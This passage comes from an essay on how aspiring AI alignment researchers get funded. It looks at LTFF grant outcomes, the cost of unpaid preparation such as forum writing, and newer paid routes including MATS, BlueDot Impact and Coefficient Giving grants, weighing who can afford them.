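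Green-Lowe was a rejected applicant who believed that funders should support more advocacy and less research. His case also concerned an organisation that had cost about $2 million, not an individual asking for a stipend. He had connections among grantmakers, since one LTFF manager had worked at his centre and he was able to question several grantmakers directly. He still couldn't find out how they had judged his application, which suggests that unclear criteria are a problem for well-connected applicants too.

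### How the grantees turned out

Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds* page. It has not yet evaluated the Transformative AI Fund, and doesn't think its earlier conclusion carries over to the new managers. Judging whether a fund treated outsiders fairly would require results for individual grantees, which an endorsement of the whole fund doesn't provide.

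Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for the results of 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Sempere rated six as having gone better than expected, five about as expected, three less well than hoped and three badly. There was too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36% of the money. Sempere left out five more grants because of perceived conflicts of interest.

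Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. This gives managers a reason to look for a track record, but that record needn't be on a forum. One successful grantee, Robert Miles, makes YouTube videos about AI alignment.

Sempere's review did not compare forum writers with other grantees, and others cannot easily make the comparison from it because most of the individual assessments are private. The method would also have made forum writers look more successful, because their work is easy to find on LessWrong. Sempere at first suspected that grantees with little online presence had failed, but follow-up enquiries showed that some had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work. A fair comparison would need results from every grantee, whether or not they had posted them. It would also need to follow the people the fund rejected, since wrongly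 rejected outsiders would be among them.

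## What unpaid writing costs and who can afford it

Even complete results for everyone the LTFF rejected would leave out people who never applied because they couldn't afford to prepare. Nicholas Kross, a programmer who wanted to become an alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that by the time someone is good enough to get a grant, they have already spent a lot of time studying without pay, probably alongside a job or a degree.

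Kross explained this objection about unpaid time more fully in May 2023. Kross had to pay for rent and food, so working on alignment full-time would require a grant or a job. Funders and employers would want evidence of ability first, and the recommended way to provide it was to write on a blog or LessWrong until there was enough. But Kross already worked full-time, slept badly, and couldn't take medication for evening work without sleeping even worse. By the end of the working day, Kross no longer had the energy to write clearly about alignment.

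Kross also doubted that posts would show the right qualities. A CV could list a computer science degree and some software engineering, but strangers can't easily check Kross's best skills, which were learning quickly, knowing about many subjects and coming up with ideas. Public notes on technical reading would mostly show conscientiousness, and another technical project would take time away from original research.

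### Ideas that are too risky to publish

Some alignment ideas could also help companies build more capable AI. Kross was especially worried about this because he or she was interested in Wentworth's work on abstraction, where good ideas might have both uses. People who take the risk seriously may keep their best ideas to themselves, so a fund manager who reads their posts sees only the weaker ones. Demonstrating skill instead doesn't fully solve the problem, since a new machine learning algorithm could speed up capabilities too.

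An applicant can describe a sensitive idea privately, but the manager then has to trust them with it. A commenter with their own alignment agenda pointed out that funders can't easily tell whether someone will keep a powerful advance from leaking and resist profiting from it. Unpublished ideas also can't contribute to the field incrementally, so they have to be valuable on their own, which makes them riskier to fund. The commenter thought organisations handled this better, because they can vet a person thoroughly once and then supervise them on several projects. A funder without time for such checks will probably rely on references.

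MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, has started a separate Residency for experienced researchers. It encourages people whose best work is confidential or unpublished to apply. But MATS accepts at most 30 residents a year and expects them to have "a substantial body of work", so the Residency does little for a beginner with a risky idea.

### What the preparation costs

Wentworth suggested 12 to 16 weeks of work before a first application, and reported earning about $90,000 a year. At that salary, full-time preparation costs roughly $21,000 to $28,000 in forgone income. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report, managers recommended giving him $50,000 for six months. At that rate, the estimate would be about a tenth higher.

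The risk of rejection increases the expected cost of each grant. If every attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success, the expected cost per grant is the cost of one attempt divided by that chance. Ten people who each have a 30% chance would together forgo about $210,000 to $280,000 and win three grants on average.

| Chance of success | Cost per grant, 12 weeks | Cost per grant, 16 weeks |
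|---|---|---|
| 60% | $35,000 | $46,000 |
| 30% | $69,000 | $92,000 |
| 16% | $130,000 | $173,000 |

The lower two rates are the LTFF's acceptance rates for 2022–23 and 2020, and 60% is the 2022–23 rate after excluding the half of applications assumed to be hopeless. All three are rough proxies for a prepared newcomer's chance, partly because researchers with good references and earlier grants raise them. The table also assumes that each attempt starts from nothing, but posts stay online and a second application should take much less work than the first.

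Forgone income is also a poor measure of hardship. A student may give up very little pay but have no savings to live on, while a senior engineer gives up far more and can probably afford it. For many people, the hardship depends on whether they could pay the rent for three or four months and then cope with a rejection. Those who are rejected will still have learned something about the field and whether research suits them. *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* treats explaining your approach as both part of the research and "a necessary step to get paid".

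People who write part-time keep their salary but give up their evenings. Twelve to 16 weeks at 40 hours a week is 480 to 640 hours, which would take 48 to 64 weeks at ten hours a week. That is about as long as Byrnes spent blogging in his free time. But 40 hours may be more than people manage in a full-time week. *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* describes a grantee who planned about 25 hours of deep work a week and fell short even with funding. At 25 hours a week, the same preparation takes 300 to 400 hours, or 30 to 40 weeks of evenings. Someone with Kross's health problems might not manage a year of evening work as Byrnes did.

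People who leave a career may lose more than months of pay. One alignment researcher argued that funding people project by project assumes they can leave their work for a year and then go back. In practice they may need a year of study before the project, and two years away could leave them almost no chance of returning to their old career. The researcher thought a first grant was quite easy to get and that the real problem was what came after.

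### Grants for beginners since 2022

Kross got a similar answer in 2022 from someone who said Kross was "wildly underestimating" how easily broadly competent people with an interest in alignment, but no experience, could get money to build skills. The replier considered this a strength of the field. If the money was that easy to get, much of the objection fails, because a grant would pay for the months of study. Kross answered "Big if true" and found Wentworth's guide and the growing number of contests and prizes encouraging, but conceded the point only partly.

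Money was unusually easy to get at the time. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose wealth paid for many grants in the field, collapsed in late 2022. In July 2023, Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had gone from having money left over to having more promising applications than they could fund. He concluded that grants for building skills and training junior people now made a lot less sense to grantmakers. His report was based on conversations with them, but someone from the LTFF confirmed in the comments that the fund needed money.

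One commenter calculated that the LTFF's median AI safety grant in 2022 was only $19,000, less than 12 weeks of pay at Wentworth's rate. They also thought the shortage was worse for individuals than for organisations, partly because assessing a small grant takes about as much work as assessing a large one. Another commenter suspected that the real divide was between people the grantmakers knew and people they didn't.

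The shortage also made waiting for a decision more expensive. The Long-Term Future Fund put some applications on hold in 2023, and one person who applied at the end of April heard nothing for months despite emailing twice. The fund apologised. An applicant with savings can wait that long, but others may have to take whatever job they can get.

The LTFF did not return to its earlier approach. In late 2024 one of its managers expected it to make fewer grants to people at the very start of their careers, and to favour people who were already successful in another field or who had some training and could do useful research straight away. The manager cited MATS fellows as an example of the second group, and said more than two-thirds of a typical cohort applied to the LTFF.

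By 2026 the field had much more money. The large programmes that had taken over from the LTFF included career-transition grants, and *Closing the LTFF* describes funders working out how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion in 2026 across its work on global catastrophes, which includes biosecurity as well as AI, according to its job advert *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks*. The 2022 reply to Kross is therefore more convincing now than in 2023, at least for people who meet the new programmes' criteria.

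### Who the paid routes reach

Career-transition grants are the most direct answer to the objection, because they can pay for the learning itself. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to people in any country and at any career stage, and covers independent study and unpaid internships. Applicants write a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, and attach a budget, a CV and any university transcripts. The funder aims to decide within six weeks. It considers need to some extent, since it may turn down promising people who have found equivalent money elsewhere.

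It also looks for people who have "deeply engaged" with global catastrophic risk or the long-term future. They don't have to prove this on a forum. Coefficient Giving's profiles of four past recipients include a BlueDot course, a Harvard master's degree, a start-up and a background in constitutional law, but no forum posts. One recipient, Bryce Cai, estimated that the move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without the grant. The funder chose these success stories, so they don't show how a typical applicant fares.

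BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, offers two kinds of grant that could replace unpaid preparation. Its Career Transition Grants provide $20,000 to $200,000 for full-time work. Applying takes about 45 minutes, and a decision takes about two weeks. BlueDot has awarded 84 of these grants for a total of $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each. Its Rapid Grants go up to $20,000. It has made 1,359 of them for a total of $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200, which is less than two weeks of Wentworth's pay. Applicants can't work out their odds from these totals without knowing how many people applied.

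BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants come close to a short paid trial. BlueDot decides in five days on average, and people can ask for time to explore something new. A funder could offer a promising stranger four weeks' pay, about $6,900 at Wentworth's rate, and then judge the result. That would move much of the financial risk from the applicant to the funder, though someone would still have to choose the people and read their work. BlueDot is more likely to fund people who have taken or helped to run its courses, so some applicants may do unpaid coursework instead of unpaid writing.

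MATS pays for a longer trial with more supervision. Its *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week for winter 2027, or $19,200 for 12 weeks, plus travel, housing and weekday meals. The autumn 2026 programme paid $5,000 a month, or about $1,150 a week. The new stipend is 92% of Wentworth's rate, not counting the free housing, so few people at his level of pay would lose much by taking part. Applicants don't need experience in AI safety, and in early 2026 MATS (2026) estimated that the initial application took one to two hours.

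MATS is difficult to get into. Its *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows, and 1,454 people completed applications for that cohort, so about 7% got a place. For summer 2026, the programme made offers to about 120 of its 2,210 applicants, a little over 5%. The application numbers come from *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned analysis of the programme's data.

Another part of that analysis, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), found that references from AI safety organisations helped applicants more than any other kind. These references were only modestly related to mentors' later ratings of the fellows, and other information in the applications accounted for most of that link. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Across three cohorts, the applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. MATS pays people who might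 otherwise have to write for free, but it may still favour applicants with contacts in the field, and it probably rejects many who would have done well.

The programme also suits people who can leave home for three months. Fellows normally work 40 hours a week in Berkeley or London. MATS may allow remote work, depending on the mentor, especially for people with family obligations. Only exceptionally strong candidates with other major responsibilities can drop to 20 hours, and their stipend falls in proportion. Fellows who need a J-1 visa for the United States can't work part-time there, and MATS offers no visa support for London.

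Prizes help people without savings less. Kross entered contests, and in 2023 was writing posts for one run by Open Philanthropy. A contest that judges only the entry gives an unknown writer a fair chance without references. But it pays after the work is finished, and usually only the winners, so entrants have to consider whether they can afford to write without pay, as they would with unpaid posts.

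Where an applicant lives can matter too. *Lightcone Commons* accepts applications from anywhere, but Habryka warned that, in his experience, sending grants to Russia or India was nearly impossible. A researcher in India suggested paying for research under a commercial contract instead, because Indian law treats payments for services differently from foreign donations. Habryka thought that might be much easier and promised to look into it.

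No funder seems to have published data on its applicants' savings, household income or caring duties, or compared acceptance rates by country. Nobody knows how many capable people unpaid preparation keeps out, or whether the newer grants reach them. A founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued in 2023 that almost nobody with a family or an established career would risk independent research. The founder also had the impression, based only on anecdotes, that it put off women more than men.
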